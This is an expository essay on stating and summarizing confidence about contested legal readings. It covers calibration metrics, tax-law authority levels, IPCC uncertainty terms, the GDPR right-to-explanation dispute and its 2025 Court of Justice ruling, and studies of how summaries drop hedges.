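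Checking a model's forecasts takes a long record of rulings, because a single ruling can't prove a forecast wrong. A forecaster who gives a reading a 70% chance expects courts to reject it three times in ten. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, compares relying on one outcome to judging a 70% statement by one flip of a coin. If courts adopt just 50 of 100 readings that a model rated at 70%, its forecasts are too high. Such a record builds slowly, because the US Supreme Court decides only around 60 argued cases a year on all subjects. Each forecast must also name a court and a deadline, or no ruling can count against it.

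A forecast of how one court will rule misleads a reader whose dispute will end in a different court. In December 2005, a Chicago family's case would have gone to judges bound by Seventh Circuit precedent, whatever the Supreme Court might do later. A forecast also doesn't help the judge deciding the case, because she can't find out what the law requires by predicting her own vote. Holmes thought that a decision on a truly disputed question can only "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place". If so, a new appointment to the court can change the forecast while the statute and the arguments stay the same.

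A claim about the share of experts who hold a reading is easier to test, since anyone can survey the same group again. But small surveys are unreliable. If seven of ten education lawyers hold a reading, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all such lawyers runs from about 35% to 93%. People may also mistake the share for their chance of winning. And the share overstates the support for a reading if most of the experts simply followed one of the others.

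The share of experts who favor a reading also doesn't measure how sure each expert is. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports on people who judged whether a statement followed from a text or a picture and rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. Their confidence was lower on the items that divided them, but still fairly high. Lawyers who split 70–30 may likewise nearly all be sure of their view, and "experts are 70% confident" would then misdescribe them.

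### Whether hard cases have right answers

A credence in a reading makes sense only if there is a right answer about what the text means. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought there almost always is. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts". Tom and Tim have signed a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious, and hardly any legislator considered the question before voting.

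Many lawyers would say that the law has no answer here. One argument is that if lawyers would still disagree after learning every fact about what people did and thought, nothing is left that could make one side right. Dworkin replies by imagining a literary game in which players debate facts about David Copperfield that Dickens never supplied, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. No document could settle that, but one answer may better explain what David later does, and players who disagree can often still roughly rank the arguments by plausibility.

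Dworkin thinks legal argument works similarly. On his account, a proposition of law is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for its opposite. He judges a justification by how well it fits the settled law and how good it is as political morality. He accepts that some questions about a novel have no answer, such as David Copperfield's blood type, because nothing in the book bears on them. In a developed legal system, with thousands of settled rules to fit, he expects questions with no answer to be "so rare as to be exotic".

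His opponents can accept much of this and still expect more ties. A moral skeptic thinks that no justification is morally better than another, so for the skeptic, moral argument cannot break a tie on fit. If Endicott is right that vague laws are sometimes indeterminate, some questions about Sunday contracts may have no answer.

If Dworkin is right, credences in "valid" and "not valid" must add up to nearly 100%. If he is wrong, someone could reasonably give 40% to "valid", 30% to "not valid" and 30% to there being no answer. Reporting only the 40% would then suggest 60% support for "not valid", twice the real figure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a similar mistake in asking a chatbot for a term's ordinary meaning, because the person asking assumes that one correct answer exists. Even a perfectly reliable model could not make that assumption true.

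No event can prove a credence in a legal reading wrong. On Dworkin's view courts can misread the law, so a Supreme Court ruling would not refute a belief about what the law was the day before, though the ruling becomes part of the settled law that later readings have to fit. Bad reasoning can discredit a credence. A model that gives 70% to each of two incompatible readings has contradicted itself, and one whose number changes substantially when the user rephrases the question has no stable credence to report. Readers may still mistake a careful credence for a forecast of how a court will rule, which is most dangerous when the speaker thinks a court is likely to get the law wrong.

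### Three ways to score a stated confidence

The usual measure of confidence calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 dates at 95% confidence and gets 54 right, which is 90%. It gives another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

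A model can get a perfect ECE without being informative. If it is right 70% of the time overall and attaches "70%" to every answer, its ECE is 0, but the number gives readers no help in telling its good answers from its bad ones. The *Brier score* catches this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong:

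Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model that always answers "70%" scores 0.21. Suppose another model gives the same answers, but assigns 90% confidence to half of them, which are right 90% of the time, and 50% to the rest, which are right 50% of the time. It scores 0.17, although both models have an ECE of 0. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Some developers therefore also base training rewards on it.

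Both measures, in their usual form, need an answer key. *DistCE*, short for human distribution calibration error, needs only a record of how people divided. It comes from Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, and it measures *human calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and the distribution of human judgments. For each possible answer, take the difference between the model's probability p and the share q of people who chose it, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

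DistCE = ½ × Σ |p − q|

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights vote 5 to 2 that a government violated someone's rights, and a model had assigned a 95% probability to a violation and 5% to no violation. The judges' shares are 0.714 and 0.286, so the model is off by 0.236 on each answer. DistCE is half the sum of these differences, or about 0.24. An accuracy test would count the model's prediction as fully correct because it favored the majority's answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, applied DistCE to that court's real votes.

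The Brier score can rank the models either way on this case, depending on what they are scored against. Against the ruling, the 95% model gets 0.0025, and a model that gave the judges' exact split gets 0.08, which is much worse. Against each judge's vote, the 95% model averages 0.26 and the exact-split model 0.20. A forecast of who will win should be scored against the ruling, and a claim about how far judges agree against their individual votes.

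Seven votes are also a small sample. If a large pool of judges were evenly divided, a randomly chosen panel of seven would still split 5 to 2 or more lopsidedly about 45% of the time. A DistCE of 0.24 in one case may therefore partly reflect which judges happened to be on the panel.

### When the majority is the answer key

Researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan and colleagues argue that this makes ECE meaningless wherever people truly disagree. They imagine a perfect model that always reports the exact share of people who would choose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower whenever people are divided. ECE counts that gap as error. On 100 cases that all split 5 to 2, the perfect model would be right every time with 71% confidence, for an ECE of 0.29. A model that gave the majority's answer with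 100% confidence every time would have an ECE of 0.

They confirmed this on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The perfect model had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task. They then applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction left fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

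Baan and colleagues also proposed comparing the entropy of the two distributions. This shows whether a model is as uncertain as the people are, but *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that entropy stays the same when the probabilities are swapped between readings. In the 5–2 case, a model that gave 71% to the losing side would have no entropy error.

One response is to keep expected calibration error (ECE) but change the answers it is computed against. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one person's answer at random for each item, compute ECE against those answers, and average the result over 100 draws. They demonstrate this with artificial data in which people split 70–30 on one cluster of items. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority made the model look better calibrated by lowering ordinary ECE from 3.25% to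 1.11%, but it raised the error against randomly drawn answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Tao and colleagues also found that a correction fitted to one randomly chosen answer per item worked as well as one fitted to everyone's answers. Their tests used images and sentence pairs, but if the result carries over to law, a developer could fit the correction using one judge's vote from each of many cases.

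ECE measured against individual judges' votes still averages over cases, so it can hide errors that matter to a summarizer. Suppose half of a set of seven-judge rulings are unanimous and half are 4–3, and a model gives the winning side about 79% every time. Across the whole set, a randomly chosen judge agrees with the winning side about 79% of the time, so the ECE is about 0. Yet the model is off by about 0.21 in every case, because it understates agreement in the unanimous rulings and overstates it in the 4–3 rulings. A summary usually concerns one provision, so DistCE, which measures the error in each case, is the better check.

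Leznik extends the idea of a graded answer key to any label that is a probability, such as a radiologist's statement that a scan is 70% likely to show cancer. The probability a legal scholar assigns to a reading could serve the same purpose. But a model that copied an overconfident scholar would score perfectly, so the scholar's track record needs checking first.

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), argues that one set of probabilities should not represent both human disagreement and the model's own uncertainty. If a model divides its probability evenly between two answers, people may be evenly divided, or the model may have no information about the question. The paper proposes using the probabilities to represent human disagreement and estimating the model's errors separately, for example with a second model trained to predict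 them. Similarly, a summarizer can record an estimate of how judges divide, along with the evidence for that estimate. An even split based on forty rulings should lead to a different summary than an even split assumed because the search found nothing.

### How far to trust a model's own number

A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to words, a number it states in its answer, or behavior such as refusing to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable and that any test should name the one it used. Scher's scores for Ninth Circuit cases came from word probabilities, but people reading a summary see the stated number instead.

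The confidence ratings that models give tend to be too high. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that current models, like people, are on average more confident than they are accurate. In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that chatbots remained confident on modern statutory cases even as their accuracy declined. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, rated its confidence at 9.4 out of 10 on average. Perplexity, which averaged 8.8, invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach of contract where the statute required 30 days' notice.

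*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, on 1,000 questions that required picking the right legal holding from a list. When the list contained no right answer, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialized decision models. Making it abstain below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but developers can find the right cutoff only by testing on questions with known answers, which don't exist for contested readings.

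Models are no better at reporting their uncertainty about how people divide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a model predicted how ChaosNLI's annotators had split. Its error was three times what chance variation among annotators would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models that scored students' work reported less confidence when human raters disagreed, but Claude Haiku's average fell only from 91% to 83%, and Gemini Lite's from 99% to 98%. A developer could use a drop like Claude Haiku's to choose items for review, but a reader who saw "83%" would not suspect that the raters had disagreed.

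### Scales from tax law and climate science

American tax lawyers grade readings because penalties depend on the grade. A taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax can owe an extra 20% of the underpayment, but usually not on an item for which there was "substantial authority". The current definition of that term is in *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The test for the lowest of the levels below comes from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

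| Level | Official test |
|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Reasonably based on one or more recognized authorities, and more than "merely arguable" |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities have substantial weight in relation to contrary ones |
| More likely than not | More than a 50% likelihood of being upheld |

Lawyers also write "should" and "will" opinions, which express more confidence, but those levels come from professional custom and not from this regulation.

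"More likely than not" is a forecast. An earlier rule from 1985, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6661–3 Substantial authority*, referred to the likelihood of a position being "upheld in litigation". A rule for people who prepare tax returns, reprinted by Tax Notes, speaks of a position "being sustained on its merits" and forbids counting the chance that the tax agency never audits the return. The tax standard is therefore about how a position would fare if someone challenged it, and a summary of the law should judge readings the same way.

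"Substantial authority" measures the weight of legal sources and is not a probability. Practitioners often put it at about 40%, but the regulation contains no figure and allows opposing positions to both qualify. Authority includes statutes, regulations, court cases and congressional committee reports, but not treatises, journal articles or the opinions of tax professionals, although the sources they rely on may count. The taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant. A position can qualify on a well-reasoned interpretation of the statute alone.

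Under a similar test, both readings of the fee provision in *Murphy* would probably have had substantial authority in 2005, since each had the support of at least one appeals court. The term "substantial authority" could easily mislead the family, because it sounds like "probably right" but the regulation sets the standard below an even chance. A summary that uses the scale should add that a position with substantial authority may still lose.

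Climate scientists had to separate different kinds of uncertainty too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments, and its three working groups once used different methods. The IPCC's *Annex A* explains that one relied mainly on likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement in words. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, which followed a July 2010 meeting, set up two common measures. *Confidence* in a finding depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far the sources agree. *Likelihood* is the probability of an event or outcome. The IPCC text that GreenFacts reprints expresses confidence in words and may give likelihood as a number.

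Judging evidence and agreement separately works well for legal readings. A new statute with one trial court ruling has perfect agreement but very little evidence. The French budget question had little of either, at least in the sources anyone could read for free. The Second Amendment before *Heller* shows why the quality of evidence matters as well as the amount. Lower courts agreed for decades, but many dismissed challenges by citing one 1939 case, so there was less independent reasoning behind their agreement than the number of rulings suggested.

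Agreement among courts partly makes the law, because judges follow precedent, whereas agreement among scientists does not change the temperature they measure. A summarizer can therefore reasonably give more weight to agreement among courts than to agreement among scholars.

Likelihood terms are also easy to overuse. In slides published by the scientists' network ENSSER (2025), IPCC chair Jim Skea criticizes an "over-enthusiastic" sentence that adds a probability to an already complicated claim about emissions pledges. A legal summary has even less room for such complexity, so one probability per sentence is enough.

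### Wording that names its target

A statement of confidence should make clear what it estimates, and a forecast should also name the court and the period. The examples below use the fee provision as it stood in December 2005. Their numbers and survey are invented.

| What the writer means | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast | "Parents will probably have to pay for their own experts." | "If the Supreme Court decides this question by the end of 2007, there is about a 70% chance that it will make parents pay for their own experts." |
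| A share of experts | "Experts are 70% sure that parents must pay." | "Seven of the ten education lawyers in a 2005 survey think the statute makes parents pay." |
| A credence | "It is 70% likely that the statute excludes expert fees." | "The model puts 70% on the reading that excludes expert fees. This is its view of the arguments and not a prediction about any court." |
| Weight of authority | "Both sides have strong support." | "Three federal appeals courts have read the statute to exclude expert fees, and one has read it to include them. Each ruling binds only the lower courts in that court's area." |
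| Evidence and agreement | "The law is uncertain." | "Few federal appeals courts have ruled on this, and they disagree." |

Most public summaries should use the last two kinds of statement, because a reader can check them against the rulings. A summary can include a percentage from a survey if it identifies who answered. It should give a percentage for a forecast only if the forecaster has a tested record on similar questions. The model's credence should stay in the working notes, where a reviewer can use it to find weak spots in the argument.

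Readers can misunderstand even a clear conditional forecast, such as "If the Supreme Court decides the fee question, there is a 70% chance it will rule against parents." If the Court had only a 10% chance of deciding the question by the end of 2007, the chance of a ruling against parents by then would be 7%. A family that remembered only "70%" would badly overestimate it. The summary should therefore begin with the rule that binds the reader's local courts now and give the forecast afterward.

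## Writing the summary so that the disagreement survives

Even after a writer has collected the readings, named who holds them and judged the strength of each, all of this can be lost when a model cuts the material to a paragraph. Minor words and phrases such as "should", "some scholars" or "at least" often show that there is a disagreement. The paragraph still reads well without them, so the loss is easy to miss.

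A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Vienna, whom the court papers call CK. A company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and found it too poor. She wanted to know why, but scholars disagreed for years about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people in her position a right to an explanation.

Article 22 of the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can at least ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result. The article does not mention an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) lets people obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Under Recital 71, in the preamble, safeguards "should" include a right "to obtain an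 explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding in the way articles are.

### Two readings of the same articles

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi set out the narrower reading in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), a year before the regulation took effect. They distinguished a general account of how a system works, such as the types of data it uses, from the reasons for one decision, such as how it weighed a particular applicant's data. In their view, the regulation guaranteed only a right to the general account, which they called a "right to be informed".

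Those who denied that Article 22 of the GDPR contains a right to an explanation had three main arguments. First, the article lists its safeguards clearly and leaves explanation out. Explanation appears only in a recital, and the Court of Justice had already held that a recital cannot itself constitute a rule. Second, the drafting history suggested that the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the article and the final text moved it to the recital. Third, they thought it unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that no binding provision clearly stated. They accepted that a court might one day read such a duty into Article 22.

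Selbst and Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that the debate had concentrated on the wrong article. They argued that the right came from the words "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15. On their reading, the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training. It should at least allow her to use her other rights, for example by telling her enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

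Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between the system and the decision. Once developers have trained a model, it generally gives the same output for the same input, so applying a complete account of the model to a person's data would reveal why that person got their result. This argument is strongest for a complete account, which neither side thought the regulation required. A short general description could still leave CK with no idea why the operator refused her. So the two sides actually disagreed about how much a person must learn before the information counts as "meaningful".

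The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both find a right to some explanation of how the system works. Selbst and Powles worried that hurried lawyers would cite the other paper's title as authority that no such right exists at all. A model that retrieves only titles and abstracts could easily make the same mistake.

### How a dispute disappears

Human writers were already losing parts of this dispute in 2016. Wachter and colleagues quote an early paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, which popularized the idea of a right to explanation. In a single sentence, Goodman and Flaxman write that the recitals are not law and that Recital 71 "explicitly requires" companies to take measures against discrimination. The recital's own verb is "should". A summary of that sentence would probably keep the requirement and drop the remark about the recitals, and so present a binding duty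 that the recital did not create.

A summary can present a scholar's reading as the meaning of the text, just as it can an agency's. For example, a model with limited space may shorten "Selbst and Powles read Article 15 to require enough information to contest a decision" to "Article 15 requires enough information to contest a decision", which also sounds more useful.

A summary can just as easily lose the limits of a rule. It might naturally replace the clumsy phrase "solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects" with "decisions made by algorithms", which also covers a film recommendation, and a loan that a bank employee approved after seriously considering a computer's advice.

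In legal texts, "may" often grants a power instead of expressing doubt. Under the statute in *Murphy*, a court "may" award fees to winning parents, in its discretion. "The district may have to pay" sounds like a forecast, while "the district must pay" removes the judge's choice. "The judge can decide whether to make the district pay" avoids both problems. An instruction to preserve every "may" would therefore not be enough, because the writer has to work out whether the word grants a power or expresses doubt.

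### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured how often models drop a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks a statement as less than certain. Dropping "possible" from "possible pneumonia" may lead a doctor to start treatment immediately instead of ordering another scan, and the stakes in law are similar.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used 1,200 clinical documents, including parts of discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 pairs in them, each made up of a condition and the words that marked its status. The researchers used five status levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. Three models, all released in 2025, then rewrote each document twice, once as a short summary for another clinician and once in plain language for the patient.

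Each model did this with a basic prompt and with a "guarded" one that told it to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The ranges below cover Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b.

| Task and prompt | Conditions still mentioned | Of those, original level kept | Of those, rewritten as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
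| Clinician summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

Models overwhelmingly erred by making statements more certain, and made them less certain in only about 1% to 2% of cases. The guarded prompt helped everywhere, but it helped more in summaries for clinicians than in versions for patients, who are less able to notice a mistake.

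The losses also multiply. With the guarded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 68% of the conditions in its clinician summaries and kept the right level for 63% of those, so about 42% of the original pairs were intact. With the basic prompt, 11% were intact in its patient versions. A leaflet based on a summary would lose more, because the second rewrite can drop hedges that the first one kept.

These percentages are less precise than they look. About a third of the pairs were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the averages don't measure hedges alone. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the program's pairs and judged 82% correct. The matching method could also miss a condition that a model had put into everyday words, which would exaggerate the losses in the patient versions. These problems probably don't explain why models so rarely erred toward doubt.

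In a separate test, Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one statement at a time and asked it to identify the statement's level. It was right 78% of the time. Models apparently recognize hedges more easily than they preserve them when shortening a document. The notes a summarizer makes on each source before drafting should therefore include the hedge on every disputed claim.

Counting hedges alone would be a poor check. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) compared transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries written by Qwen2, an older model. Conversational hedges such as "I feel that" were much rarer in the summaries, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" were slightly more common. Words expressing certainty were also rarer, so the summaries were not simply more assertive.

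The summaries still misled a classifier, which mistook 32 of the 64 misleading videos for sound ones when given summaries, but only 1 when given full transcripts. Wake and colleagues suspect that the summaries made poor advice look coherent and authoritative, partly by making institutional and technical terms more prominent. The difference between the two kinds of hedge also matters for law, because a summary that replaces "I feel that" with "it is considered that" keeps the doubt but no longer shows who had it. The study counted words and did not trace individual sentences, so it can't establish how often this happened.

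Both experiments concern medicine, so the rates may be quite different for statutes, but the guarded prompt is easy to adapt. A legal version might read: "Keep 'may', 'should' and 'must' as strong as they are in the source. Name whoever holds each disputed reading. Identify anything that comes from a preamble. Keep the limits on who and what a rule covers." Even at its best, the medical prompt left more than a third of levels wrong, so a reviewer should still compare the draft with the notes.

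### What the Court of Justice decided

An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better account of the logic of its automated process, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, five of its judges found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process worked and the result it reached for them.

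On the main point, the Court agreed with Selbst and Powles. The right comes from the article they had relied on, and the right's main purpose is to let people contest a decision. Like them, the Court compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian one to "relevant", and the judges treated these senses as complementary. Wachter and colleagues correctly argued that Recital 71 could not create the right by itself, and the Court used it to help interpret the article. But the Court rejected their view that the right covers only a general account of the system.

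The judges also said that an explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used, and that a complicated process is no excuse for not telling them. Providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

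The Court left several questions open. It interprets EU law for national courts and does not resolve the dispute itself, so it did not say which explanation would satisfy CK. It set no general limit on what a trade secret can protect. Its answer also covers only decisions that fall under Article 22(1), not those in which a person plays a real part.

German courts soon disagreed about whether, and how far, the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain its scores. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four cases on this question, which Germany's top civil court decided in October 2026. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy and said it must explain how it weighs each type of data. They sent all four cases back to a court in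 Dresden and criticized six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers.

The Court's own press release shifted the meaning of the Austrian ruling on the day it came out. The judgment says that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), says that providing this information "could in particular be appropriate". It omits the national court, which has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and one more careless paraphrase would turn the suggestion into a duty.

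Agence Europe's headline, *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*, goes further than the judgment, under which a person "may require" an explanation, which means asking for one. A company that read only the headline might think it had to attach an explanation to every credit decision. The article's first sentence is closer to the ruling, so a model that gave extra weight to headlines would pick the less accurate version.

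### The same summary in 2018 and 2026

In June 2018, a month after the regulation took effect, a poor summary might have read:

> The GDPR requires companies to explain any decision an algorithm makes about you.

A better one takes more space:

> People can get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them (GDPR, Article 15). Scholars disagree about whether this includes the reasons for a particular decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi say people can demand only a general account of the system. Selbst and Powles say people must learn enough to contest the decision. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but is not binding by itself. The EU's top court has not ruled on this. (June 2018)

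| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Requires companies to explain" becomes "can get 'meaningful information about the logic involved'" | The article's own words do not take a side, and "explain" does |
| "Any decision an algorithm makes" becomes "fully automated decisions that significantly affect them" | The right had limits that the shorter phrase removes |
| The scholars' names appear | Each reading belongs to someone, and readers can look up the argument |
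| The narrower reading comes first | It was published first, and neither reading had more legal authority |
| The preamble gets its own sentence | Readers who find Recital 71 might otherwise take it for a binding rule |
| The last sentence and the date appear | They tell readers who could settle the question and when to check again |

By December 2026, the poor version might contain the opposite mistake:

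> Experts disagree about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's top court says companies must tell people what would have changed the result, unless this would reveal a trade secret.

It looks balanced and cites the right court, but both sentences are wrong. A good version would be:

> People in the EU can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, including how it used their personal data to reach the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in February 2025, interpreting Article 15 of the GDPR. Supplying the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. How much detail a company owes depends on the case, and courts are still working this out. (Checked December 5, 2026; the EU is considering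 changes to the GDPR.)

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Experts disagree about whether" becomes "can demand" | A court with authority has settled the point, so presenting the old debate as open is false balance |
| "People" becomes "people in the EU" | The ruling does not bind courts in the United Kingdom |
| "Automated decisions" becomes "a fully automated decision that significantly affects them" | The ruling covers only decisions under Article 22(1) |
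| The duty to say what would have changed the result disappears | The judgment says only that a national court could find this sufficient |
| The sentence on the algorithm appears | A company might otherwise think that sending its formula meets the duty |
| "Unless this would reveal a trade secret" becomes a decision for a court or regulator | The company cannot decide this for itself |
| The remaining doubt moves to the amount of detail | National courts are now arguing about that |
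| A source and a date appear | Readers can check the ruling and see whether the summary is out of date |

The 2026 version drops the scholars' names because their dispute no longer affects what a person can demand, though a history of the regulation would include them.

The note about possible changes needs only a clause, because a proposal is not law. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the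 text could still change.

If there is room for only one sentence, the 2018 version should report the disagreement: "Scholars disagree about whether the GDPR lets people demand the reasons for an automated decision." The 2026 version should give the rule and limit the doubt to how much detail people get: "People in the EU can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, though how much detail they get depends on the case."

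### Formats that lawyers already use

Lawyers have long had to report disagreement briefly, and a model can copy their methods. The most compact is the citation signal. In American legal writing, "but see" before a case tells the reader that the case supports the opposite view, and "contra" that it directly states the opposite. Most people don't know these terms, but a model can tell them the same thing by writing "a court in Illinois disagrees."

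Scholars put such warnings in notes and subordinate clauses. Wachter and colleagues state that recitals do not bind, then add in a footnote that Ugo Pagallo thinks recitals can alter the primary rules. *Explanation and the right to explanation*, a philosophy article, reports that some people find such a right in the GDPR, "though this is a matter of some legal controversy", and cites both sides. Adding that nine-word clause would have fixed the poor 2018 summary.

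Authors can also label their own claims. Selbst and Powles make four observations about "meaningful information" and say they think the first must be true and the other three are open to interpretation. *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, describes both camps before stating that its writers "wholeheartedly agree" with the broader reading. Readers can discount that opinion because they know whose it is. A model that summarized only the article's conclusion would omit both the other camp and the reason to treat the conclusion with caution.

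The Congressional Research Service, which writes for members of Congress of both parties, usually attributes a disputed reading to the court or judge that adopted it. Its account of *NLRB v. SW General* gives Chief Justice Roberts's reading and Justice Sotomayor's, with the textual argument for each. Its *Congressional Court Watcher* series lists recent appeals court rulings that create or deepen a conflict with other courts. Attributing readings this way suits a summary for officials or lawyers, who need to know which court said what and can follow the reference.

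The Restatements solve a harder problem, because they have to state a rule even where courts disagree. In these books, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out areas of law such as contracts and torts. Each section starts with a short rule in bold type, followed by comments and worked examples that explain how it applies. The Reporters' Notes then discuss the decisions behind the rule, including contrary ones. Readers can find a clear rule quickly and then check how much support it has.

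A model could organize its summary like a Restatement, with the rule first, then its limits, then the competing authorities. Because people quote the rule without the notes, the model has to mention any serious dispute alongside the rule, even if the details come later. A Restatement's rule also has no legal force until a court adopts it, and its drafters sometimes choose a minority view because they think it is better. A summary that borrows the rule should therefore attribute it to the American Law Institute.

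### How readers respond

A summary that preserves disagreement is useful only if people understand it and act sensibly on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of their own answers right. They probably did better because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

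The first-person phrase reduced overreliance more in the experiment, but it presents a legal disagreement as the model's own uncertainty. If two appeals courts disagree, "I'm not sure whether parents can recover expert fees" suggests that a better model, or a lawyer, would know. "Appeals courts disagree about whether parents can recover expert fees" is more accurate. The experiment did not test that kind of sentence, so it may not reduce overreliance as much.

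Giving both sides can also mislead readers about how much support each side has. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They were worse at telling the issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they did not, although they had seen the same counts. Similarly, stating that courts split eight to one may not undo the impression left by two paragraphs of equal length. When one reading has much more support, the summary should also give it more space.

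Readers can misjudge vague words even when a summary reports only one view. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to interpret sentences from the climate panel's reports, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). The panel defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but readers tended to choose lower numbers, even when they could consult the definitions. Putting the numbers next to the words brought their estimates closer to the panel's definitions. "Courts are divided" has no official definition, so it is worth adding how many courts are on each side.

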